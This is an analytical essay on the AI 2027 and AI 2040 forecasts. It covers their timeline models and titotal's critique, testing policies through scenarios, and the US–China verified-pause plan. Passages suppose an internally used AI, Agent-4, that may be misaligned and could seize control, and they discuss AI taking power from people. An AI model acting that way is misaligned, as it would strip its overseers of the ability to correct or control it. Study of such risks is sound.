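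A companion takeoff forecast uses much the same method to get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. It sets out harder milestones, estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next, and divides that time by the speed-up from AI at that stage. As an invented example, a step that would take humans ten years takes less than five months with a 25-fold speed-up. The assumed speed-ups start low. When OpenBrain gets its first superhuman coders in the story, it can run about 200,000 copies of the underlying model at 30 times human thinking speed, but its algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this figure their "uncertain best guess".

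### The likeliest year and the middle year

The arrival date of superhuman coders can't be earlier than the present but could be decades away, so the forecast peaks in the near future and has a long tail of later dates. This tail makes the median later than the most likely year. In Lifland's first version of the time-horizon method, the most likely year was 2026 and the median was August 2027. In the gaps method, the most likely year was 2027 and the median was December 2028. After the forecasters allowed for factors outside the models, such as wars and recessions, their medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

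The story's date of March 2027 was thus close to the most likely year but earlier than anyone's overall median. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland explained that the story's dates were near Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo then moved his median to 2028, in large part because of the timelines model, but the story kept its dates.

Many readers took 2027 for the team's central estimate, which is understandable given how the scenario was presented. The title included a year, and the story moved forward month by month, a format that shows a spread poorly. The statement that the scenario showed "something like our mode" was in its first footnote, and the medians were on a separate page. The difference between mode and median matters because, in Lifland's overall forecast, a superhuman coder had no better than even odds of arriving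 before 2030.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure that the doubling time would stay at 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doubling, 45% to doublings that get faster, and 10% to doublings that get slower. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the faster version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before it: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6. After *n* doublings the total is

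4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total rises towards 45 months but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, 45 months after March 2025.

The table compares this curve with steady doubling, leaving out any extra speed from AI doing research.

| Starting horizon and finish line | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
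|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

The third row deliberately starts from an absurd case, a useless AI that can only do tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second. On the accelerating curve, it still becomes a superhuman coder only eight months later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet would. The 80-fold gap between Jurkovic's finish line and Lifland's also comes to just eight months.

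Two numbers do matter to the forecast, the length of the first doubling and the 10% by which each later doubling shortens. Lifland and Jurkovic's range for the first doubling runs from 2.5 to nine months, which means the forecast reaches infinity after anywhere from 25 to 90 months. METR's data bear on that length, so the forecast does respond to evidence. Changing the 10% to 5% puts the limit at 90 months, and changing it to 15% puts it at 30. Lifland and Jurkovic gave ranges for most of their inputs but fixed this one at 10% in every run, without a measurement to base it on.

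### titotal's critique

The most detailed attack on the model was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025 by a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through the code as well as the write-up. titotal accepted that a curve that reaches infinity could be a fair approximation over a short stretch, but considered it an odd choice and found the write-up's reasons for it thin. The main reason was that, for a person, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because the internet has far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones.

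titotal also reported an experiment by a Reddit user, who ran the actual simulation from 15 nanoseconds. The peak stayed at mid-2026 while the median moved out to 2035. That makes sense, because about half of the runs used other curves, and those runs did respond to the change. But the year *AI 2027* borrowed for its story was near the peak, the part of the forecast that barely noticed.

Some of the other complaints were about presentation. The RE-Bench section fits a curve to past scores, but the simulation instead used date ranges that the forecasters had entered themselves. A widely shared graph of the accelerating trend did not come from the model, and its caption gave the speed-up as 15% per doubling when the model used 10%. titotal also applied the formula for AI's help with research to past years. It implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself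 thought AI tools had added only 3–30%.

Then titotal drew six curves and estimated from each when it would cross the two thresholds. Someone could defend any of the six as a fit to METR's data, given a reason to ignore the points that don't match it.

| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's line | Reaches Lifland's line |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's medians | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
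| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The point was that eleven data points can't choose between them, and a forecaster who picks one has mostly picked the answer.

Mid-2026 has passed, and the AI Futures Project still puts fully automated coding in the future, so the top row looks ruled out and the second doubtful. The long-run trend also looks too slow. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic's 4.5 months therefore holds up well, but those two figures don't settle whether the doubling time is still getting shorter.

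### What the authors conceded, and what they changed

Lifland replied within hours on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He offered titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes, apologised for the graph, dropped one of the arguments for acceleration and agreed that the RE-Bench step perhaps didn't belong in the model. He did not accept that these problems invalidated the conclusion, and he still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. He conceded that the choice of curve shape was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's gentler alternative less plausible. He thinks the case for acceleration is strongest for very long tasks, since an AI that can do a hundred years of work probably needs little extra skill to do a thousand.

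The longer answer, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, defends the whole enterprise of modelling by arguing that the alternative is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone. It also repeats *AI 2027*'s comparison with war games about Taiwan, which nobody expects to predict a war exactly but which leave the players less surprised.

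The comparison with war games works better for the story than for the dates. Officers can learn a lot from playing out an invasion without treating the game as a prediction of the year it will happen. *AI 2027* did make a claim about the year, so it matters whether its model adds information to the forecasters' hunches or just restates them. Lifland says the model changed his mind and Kokotajlo's, which is some evidence that it added information. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, thought that titotal went too far in places. In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, he attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a forecast should match past data.

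*The Practical Value of Flawed Models* makes a different defence. It argues that if the uncertainty is as extreme as titotal believes, advanced AI has a real chance of arriving within our lifetimes, and most people are doing nothing about it. That seems right, but it supports preparing for a wide range of dates rather than for 2027 in particular.

Lifland had revised the model in May 2025, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson, but the new version became public only in June. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the gaps method. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which alone added 13 months to the time-horizon median and eight to the gaps median. He also gave the 10% figure a range. The revised models still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder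 by the end of 2027.

In December 2025 the team acknowledged a bug in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. In their example, the multiplier halfway to the superhuman coder should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing this moved the median by about nine months. The bug also explains the strange result titotal got from running the model backwards, since the correct formula settles at a multiplier of 1 in the past, as it should. At the same time, the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which the April version arguably should have included.

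### The current forecasts and the 2030 baseline

By then the team had built a replacement, the AI Futures Model, with a new milestone called the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because of new measurements from METR. The project's latest revision, in August 2026, shortened the timelines slightly again and left the team somewhat more confident.

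In July 2026, Rodriguez and Cox recorded Kokotajlo's median for the next step, full automation of AI research, as the end of 2028. Superintelligence would follow some time later, so the 2030 baseline in *AI 2040* can be close to his estimate, though a little late.

The forecast years reported in the news refer to different milestones, including a superhuman coder, an automated coder, full automation of research and superintelligence. Readers need to know which one each number refers to, because a headline year can change when the definition does. The team deserves credit for revising its medians in both directions. Still, a median that moves more than a year earlier in three months is not a good reason for a government to plan around one particular year.

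### Whether superintelligence is near at all

The disputes so far are between people who expect very powerful AI but disagree about when it will arrive. Others reject the premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case against it in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity. After a method is invented, it has to be turned into a useful product, and then organisations have to reorganise around that product, which took decades with electricity. They argue that safety rules, liability and habit slow adoption, most of all where mistakes could do serious harm. They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful idea, because what people can do depends on their tools, which will include AI.

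The scenario writers answer that AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but OpenBrain can adopt its own model on the day it finishes training. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo complained that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world to automate those jobs last. If he is right, slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion and might even hide one.

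That answer only works if AI research can run without much help from the outside world. A likely obstacle is data, since current systems need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. Kokotajlo considers this the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier to progress, but thinks it matters less for AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data themselves. He adds that people who predicted such barriers for deep learning have a terrible track record, because each one they named was overcome within a couple of years. This is a fair criticism of those forecasters, but it doesn't show that the next barrier will be overcome too.

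The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came soon. They still disagree about whether it will come soon.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found *AI 2040* so implausible that he didn't know where to start. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the remark respectfully and admits that he has found no argument that moves people on Lee's side. A commenter there who deploys AI systems for a living shares Lee's doubt. The commenter says a capable model must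 overcome liability, purchasing rules and unwritten know-how before it can affect the world, and doesn't believe that more intelligence removes these obstacles.

The plan's defenders can answer part of this without claiming that AI would be omnipotent. *AI 2040* pauses AI for several years at about the level of top human experts, and most of the upheaval in its 2030s comes from systems that are cheap, fast and very numerous. Someone who shares Lee's intuition could accept that much, although the pace of the economic change is also disputed. But the case for delaying superintelligence depends on AI being able to take power from people who don't want to give it up, and Lee's and Kokotajlo's intuitions conflict on that point.

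thezvi quotes Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, as saying that steep diminishing returns make a "software only singularity" (runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips) improbable. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw a believable mathematical model of one.

Suppose that software twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and that each time the total research ever done doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2ʳ. If *r* is 1.5, the first doubling of research leaves the company with 2.8 times as many researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work but only about 70% as long, and the one after that is faster still. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long, and the explosion dies out. In both cases, each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Diminishing returns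 alone therefore don't settle the argument, which has to be about how steeply returns diminish.

Lifland's model has included diminishing returns of this general kind since the May 2025 revision. Including them delayed his forecast by about a year but did not stop the acceleration. The example also leaves out the chips researchers need for experiments, which helps Naam's case. thezvi replies that *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* don't rely on software alone, since both also include a fast build-up of chips. That is true, but relying on more chips weakens the claim that everything could happen within months, because chip factories take years to build.

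thezvi draws the practical conclusion more bluntly than most supporters would: anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, can't tell which of the two worlds he is living in, and has a proposal for people in that position.

### Scoring the story afterwards

If no superhuman coder has arrived by the end of 2027, that will be only weak evidence against a forecast that gave one a modest chance. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of arrival by then at 30%, which is within the range of Lifland's revised models, and a sceptic puts it at 5%. The forecaster has then given a 70% chance to no arrival and the sceptic 95%, so that result would favour the sceptic by about 1.4 to 1. An arrival would favour the forecaster by 6 to 1. A forecast of an unlikely but enormous event can remain credible through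 many years in which the event doesn't happen, so it needs other tests along the way.

*AI 2027* is better than most scenarios at supplying dated, measurable predictions. In its notes, it predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer use, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. It also predicted that over 2025 AI companies' revenues would triple, annual spending on data centres would double to $400 billion, and OpenBrain would reach a valuation of $1 trillion.

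In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions *AI 2027* had made for 2025. It measured how fast progress was moving relative to the scenario, rather than marking each number right or wrong. On OSWorld, for example, the best system had scored 38% when the scenario came out, and the scenario forecast a rise of 27 points. A system that reached 52% by the target date would have gained 14 points, about half the forecast pace. Across all the quantitative predictions, the team estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which it later revised to "more like 75%".

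Grading by pace is useful because it converts a miss into a new date. The scenario reaches superhuman coders 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months and get there in March 2028, and at 75% it would get there in November 2027. This calculation assumes that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, but much of the scenario's later speed comes from AI improving itself. If that feedback is weaker than the team thinks, a good score for 2025 is weak evidence about 2027.

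An average can also hide which predictions failed. The best SWE-bench scores in the summer of 2025 were about 75%, ten points below the forecast. The revenue prediction did better, at least judging by OpenAI, whose annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Combining such results into one score requires deciding how much each should count, and here the forecasters made that decision about their own work.

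The benchmark used to score a forecast can itself be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. If a forecast of 85% on such a benchmark proves wrong, the forecaster may have misjudged AI or how many of the problems anyone could pass.

Admirers of *AI 2027* tend to skip these details. thezvi calls it "a so far remarkably accurate set of predictions", which is much more favorable than the 65% figure. Both descriptions could be fair, since a story can get the order of events right and the speed wrong. But readers who see only thezvi's description may well assume that the predicted dates have been accurate too.

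Critics also complain that the grading is selective about politics. Graders mark a benchmark score whether or not it flatters the forecasters, but they can more easily count political events that match the story and pass over those that don't. In the story, for example, OpenBrain works with the US government through a particular type of defence contract. The team explains in a footnote that it isn't at all confident in that detail and chose it "for the sake of concreteness". If Washington signed such a contract, someone would surely list it as a hit, whereas the footnote could be used to excuse the miss if the contract were of a different kind.

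The remedy is to decide in advance which political claims count. *AI 2027* makes some that are specific enough to grade, such as its prediction that China will send 80% of its new AI chips to one giant site from mid-2026, which is now due. In a full grading, the grader would list this prediction next to the benchmark scores, give it a weight before anyone looked up the answer, and record a miss if the site doesn't exist.

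## Testing a policy by writing it into a story

The AI Futures Project uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by writing a plausible, detailed story in which someone tries it and seeing where it fails. Authors who have a dated storyline can add the policy at the point where a government would adopt it, then write out what follows. Scenario scrutiny tests one plan at a time, whereas CFG looked for policies that work across many futures. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many plans fail when tested this way. He was referring more to ambitious visions for handling AI in general than to the text of a particular bill.

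### The procedure

The project explains its method mostly through examples, but it comes down to five steps:

1. State the policy so that it is clear who has to do what. "Democratic, multinational development of AGI" isn't enough, because it could mean almost anything.
2. Choose a trajectory for AI: how fast it improves, who leads and what could go wrong. The author should find it plausible, and shouldn't pick it because the policy does well in it.
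3. Write down who does what and when, asking after each event what happens next.
4. Look for the point where the policy stops helping.
5. Change the policy, or something earlier in the story, and write it again.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Authors tend to have other people cooperate with their plan without giving them a reason to, so the project asks whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. For example, two countries that sign a treaty to slow AI down were racing the day before, and both are probably looking for a way out of the treaty. The project also runs role-playing exercises in which each participant pursues the goals of one company or government, which makes it harder for a single author to assume that everyone will cooperate.

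A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that the equilibrium test is useless for a president like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seem to follow ego or whim more than any national interest. The project replied that it doesn't believe the world is in equilibrium and uses the test as a sanity check. It counts against a plan if it needs a major actor to behave against its own interests, but the plan's author can still argue that the actor probably will. This seems sensible because it makes the author defend that prediction openly.

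Another reader pointed out that every concrete story also makes unstated assumptions about authority, such as who may order a pause and who can overrule it. If the story gives someone a power that nobody has in the real world, the policy has failed even if everyone's motives make sense. An author can catch this by naming the office and the legal power behind each decision.

None of this has to be long. The project thinks even a one-page story is better than nothing.

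### Strict liability, in two stories

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm its product causes, even if the company took reasonable care. Many people have proposed it for AI developers, and the AI Futures Project uses it as an example of a policy that fails.

The test is set in the world of *AI 2027*. In 2027, OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 internally to speed up AI research 50-fold. OpenBrain doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned, and DeepCent is two months behind. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control to a misaligned AI, but shutting Agent-4 down would give up its lead. If Congress had passed a strict liability law in 2026, the law might have prevented some risky public releases, but it would do little to settle OpenBrain's choice.

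Liability works through lawsuits. OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-4, so no customer has been hurt and nobody has a claim. If the worst happens, there may be no courts left to hear one. DeepCent has little to fear from American courts. OpenBrain's executives would be weighing a damages award that may never come against losing their lead within weeks.

Suppose instead that the main danger is criminals misusing AI. In this story the law works as its supporters hoped. A gang uses a publicly available model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the developer and wins, and the developer's insurer refuses to renew its cover until the model has better safeguards. Other developers notice and tighten their own safeguards.

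The project accepts this. It says that someone who worries mainly about malicious use can reject the first story, and the two sides can then argue about which future is more plausible. It criticizes people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still propose liability. It also accepts that liability could be useful as part of a larger package. For such a modest policy, it suggests finding a story in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that story is and how much the author had to change the default future to get there.

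The example is still a slightly unfair test of liability, because it shows the law's effects only at the moment of crisis. A law passed in 2026 would have had a year to change behavior before then. Insurers might have asked difficult questions about Agent-4's predecessors, and OpenBrain might have built a larger safety team. A fuller test would restart the story in 2026 with the law in force and check whether OpenBrain still faces the same choice. It probably would, with a rival two months behind, but the test is supposed to examine that assumption. The project itself calls its examples oversimplified.

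### What the story form exposes

A policy paper can recommend beating China to AGI without describing what happens next. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom the project quotes, asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. It could hack Chinese AI projects, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. These are very different policies, and some could start a war. Someone writing a scenario that covers that year has to choose one.

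Writing a policy into a story also tests the analogies behind it. In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers moved into new jobs, so governments propose retraining schemes. An author who writes about AI that can do all office work has to say where the office workers go. If they move into manual jobs, the author also has to say how long the same AI takes to solve robotics.

The best-documented success comes from the project's own drafting. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. The writers say this changed what they want governments to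 do now. A paper that called for "a verified agreement" could easily have left out when anyone would build the technology to verify it.

A decent project timetable would have caught the same mistake, so the benefit comes more from dates and dependencies than from storytelling. The repair can also be too easy, because adding a crash programme to page ten makes page thirty consistent even if the programme would fail in practice. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the published scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, although the project's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or behind schedule.

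In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to one of its critics, the AI Futures Project says it often wrote up an idea that seemed good, found that the idea contradicted another part of the plan, and had to choose between the two. The response doesn't name these ideas, so outsiders can't judge how serious the contradictions were. But the claim is plausible, because turning a list of recommendations into a schedule tends to expose conflicts between them.

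Reviewers still missed some mistakes. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he possibly regrets having basically nothing important happen in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would realistically come first and make the deal more likely. The story form let every reviewer see the order of events in the draft, which is a point in its favour, but authors can still write an implausible sequence in great detail without noticing.

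### Forecast or wish

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped criticise and improve *AI 2040* while the team was writing it, objected to its framing in an essay called *Selective Optimism*. According to thezvi's summary, Ngo calls the scenario an "optimistic forecast" and thinks readers can't tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. thezvi adds that many people reported the same trouble.

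The title refers to 2040, the year in which people hand power over to AI systems in the scenario. A reader could take that date for the best outcome the authors can imagine, the best one they think achievable, or one they expect to be popular. thezvi reports that both Ngo and the authors would prefer a slower handover, so the date is apparently a concession to what they think is feasible. Hardly anyone would guess that from the cover. This matters politically because people who want to go faster can now cite the safety advocates' own plan.

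Ngo suggested removing the dates. thezvi disagrees, arguing that critics would then have mocked the plan for having none. He is probably right, and without dates the authors might never have noticed that the verification technology was missing. A label such as "we would prefer later" would have addressed Ngo's objection while keeping the date.

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, dislikes policy scenarios as a genre. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his reasons. He objects that a scenario fixes certain assumptions, so the reader has to argue inside a framework the author chose, and that it is not very hard to design a framework that favours a particular outcome. He also objects that scenarios mix description, prediction and recommendation in one story, and that the amount of detail "can create a false sense of coherence".

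The project answered that it is very difficult to design a coherent scenario that favours a particular outcome, and cited good ideas that it had to drop. It mostly accepted the criticism that it had mixed prediction with recommendation. It wishes it had done better, says it wrote a separate page, "Plan A Assumptions", partly to clear this up, and calls the problem "an inherent difficulty of the format". It still considers scenarios the least bad way to recommend AI policy, because most policy papers let their authors avoid making real claims about the future.

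Both sides are partly right about coherence. Checking a story for contradictions tests it against its own assumptions, so a story can pass even if those assumptions are false. Andy Masley, an early reviewer whom thezvi quotes, found it surprisingly difficult to find flaws in the conclusions of *AI 2040* once he had granted its premises. Those premises include extremely rapid AI progress, very difficult alignment and good government worldwide, and he says he has "zero clue" about each of them. For a reader in his position, the scenario makes a good case that its conclusions follow from its premises but gives little reason to believe the premises.

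Friedman objects in particular that a stress test proves little if its authors take for granted the political change that their policy needs. The objection is too strict about Washington, because the authors deliberately assume that it chooses well. But they have to forecast whether Beijing would sign, so it is fair there.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the plan's advice, finds a different bias in the narrative form. It places the narrative "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". The reviewer expects the narrative to err, as most science fiction does, by describing a world that is easier for people to understand than the real one will be. Writers tend to leave out events that nobody could follow because they make bad scenes, so the story doesn't test the policy against them.

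### Evidence that detail misleads

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang complained that *AI 2027*'s very specific narrative and its authors' forecasting credentials together create the illusion that the near-term future it depicts is basically inevitable. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim in experiments.

The best-known experiment is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet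 invasion of Poland in 1983. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the effect of very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

That can't be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. Adding the invasion can't raise the probability, but it more than tripled the estimate. The invasion made a better story because it gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension. The effect was smaller in a similar pair of questions, where the average estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption was 0.22%, or 0.36% when the question also included a dramatic rise in the oil price.

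Nobody in Istanbul saw both versions, so no single forecaster contradicted themselves. The result also doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Perhaps the first group had forgotten about Poland and gave too low a figure. If so, the detail usefully reminded people of a way the event could happen. Scenario writers can reasonably claim this benefit, but only for the single event. A reader who thinks of Poland should raise their estimate of a diplomatic break, but should still rate the full story as less likely than the break alone.

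Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they tended to think the candidate they had imagined was more likely to win. Psychologists call this effect the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project knows about it and warns that authors may overrate a scenario because they have written it in painstaking detail. It calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of the method.

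Field experiments by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues give more direct evidence about professionals. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), transport infrastructure planners judged long-term investments before and after working through how those investments would do in a scenario. Using a single scenario changed their judgement, in a direction that depended on how the investment fared in it. Planners who worked with several scenarios came to prefer more flexible options.

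This supports Krier's complaint about fixed assumptions. If experts think better of an investment because it did well in one story, the person who picks the story has a lot of influence over their judgment. The liability example would affect readers the same way. They would think less of the law after reading the OpenBrain story and more of it after reading the hospital story.

Using more stories helps, but it can also distort probability estimates. Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, describes scenario exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) in which specialists considered many possible futures for a country, including the break-up of Canada. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Each future had become easier to believe, but the specialists hadn't lowered their estimates for the others to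 compensate. The open-minded specialists, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected.

None of these experiments used a 90-page story with footnotes and supplements, so the size of the effect for *AI 2040* is unknown. Still, it seems fairly clear that detail makes a future more believable to both experts and the public, whether or not that belief is justified.

### Ten likely steps

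A plan with many steps, like a long forecast, is less likely to work out because the probabilities of its steps multiply. If a plan needs ten independent steps to go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten go right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Steps in a political story usually aren't independent. Suppose a story has ten steps, and there is an 80% chance that a frightening incident makes governments take AI seriously. If that happens, each step has a 99% chance, and if it doesn't, each has only a 54% chance. Each step then has a 90% chance overall, since 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%. But the chance of all ten happening is 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.54¹⁰, or about 72%, compared with about 35% if the steps were independent. Most of the remaining risk is that no incident makes governments take AI seriously.

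Dependence can also lower a plan's chance of success. If the ten steps compete for the same money or the same few weeks of a president's attention, success in one makes the others less likely, and the total could fall below 35%. The 72% applies only if each 90% is the chance of that step on its own. If each 90% instead assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded, it already accounts for the dependence, and the plan's chance of success is 35% again.

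Critics can abuse this arithmetic too. Anyone can make a plan look hopeless by cutting it into enough pieces, so the multiplication should include only steps the plan can't survive without. In the comments under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, for instance, one of the plan's authors says that total research transparency, its rule that companies must publish their frontier research, is not "load bearing" and that looser rules would also fit.

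The authors still give Plan A low odds. Friedman reports that their individual estimates range from 3% to 15%, a little below the range Rodriguez and Cox gave for Plan A or something like it. He adds that the authors' analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If the 48% applies once a deal exists, the chance that a deal is signed and still healthy a decade later is about 2–8%.

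Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right for the plan to work. His second thought, quoted by thezvi, was that the problem is really hard and this is the best plan available. Both can be true, because a plan with a 5% chance of working can still be the best option, but odds that low are a reason to want a second plan in case it fails.

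### Checks for the writer

The easiest improvement is to mark each important event as a forecast, an assumption or a recommendation. *AI 2040* has its separate page of assumptions, and Thomas Larsen answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. But readers of *AI 2027* overlooked medians that were on another page, so the labels ought to be in the story itself. For a few events in *AI 2040*, they might look like this:

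| Event | Label | What a critic should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 | Forecast | Is the evidence for the date good? |
| The American government follows the authors' advice | Assumption | Does the plan still work if it follows only half? |
| Governments pay for a crash programme on verification | Recommendation | Is this the best use of the money? |
| The programme succeeds in time | Forecast | Has similar technology ever arrived this fast? |
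| China signs, then looks for ways to gain an advantage | Forecast | Why is signing better for China than refusing? |
| People hand power to AI in 2040 | Recommendation, limited by a forecast of what is feasible | What date would the authors choose if they could? |

The verification programme takes up two rows, one for funding it and one for whether it succeeds, because only the funding is a choice. Splitting events this way is tedious, but it prevents a recommendation from including an unexamined forecast.

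Labels don't show how confident the author is. The AI Futures Project admits that nobody wants to read "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", and suggests putting such probabilities in footnotes and expandable boxes. The most important probabilities are those for the steps the plan requires, so a writer short of time could start with those.

Writers can also borrow the Istanbul design. They ask one group of reviewers how likely a one-sentence outcome is, such as "the United States and China are still keeping to an AI agreement in 2036". A second group reads the full story and estimates the probability that all of it happens. If the second group's estimate is higher, the detail is making the story seem more likely than it should.

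Finally, someone who dislikes the policy should write the next story, keeping the labelled assumptions, changing one forecast, and following the consequences as far as the original did. The project suggests several "what if" questions the critic could use: alignment turns out much harder than expected, a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or progress is slow enough for China to build its own chip industry. If the policy fails in a story as believable as the original, the authors know what to fix next.

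## What AI 2040: Plan A recommends

The AI Futures Project used *AI 2040* to apply scenario scrutiny to a whole strategy, Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and let each other verify compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than in the baseline. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". Kokotajlo explains most of how the plan works in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the full transcript of the 80,000 Hours interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised. Alexander explains other parts in his essay for Astral Codex Ten.

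### From the 2028 election to 2040

The scenario opens in 2027, when AI systems are more capable and their makers richer, but people still have to manage the systems. For that year it lists small steps that a government could take without any deal, such as paying for verification devices, making companies disclose more about how they train models, and hiring people who can evaluate AI. Kokotajlo has since suggested a bigger step, capping the share of compute that AI companies use for research and training at 20%, down from perhaps half, and leaving the rest for customers. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%, though he says he hasn't thought it through in detail.

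In the scenario, AI is disrupting several professions by 2028, as it has already changed programming, and it becomes the main issue in that year's presidential election. The winner proposes a deal to China, and the two countries agree in 2029, about a year before AI systems would have taken over AI research. The United States stops keeping its training methods secret, although they are ahead of China's, but keeps its lead in compute.

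Each government then declares how many AI chips it has, where they are and how many more its factories are making. Both countries stop training new models for about six months while technicians install monitoring equipment. Customers can keep using existing models.

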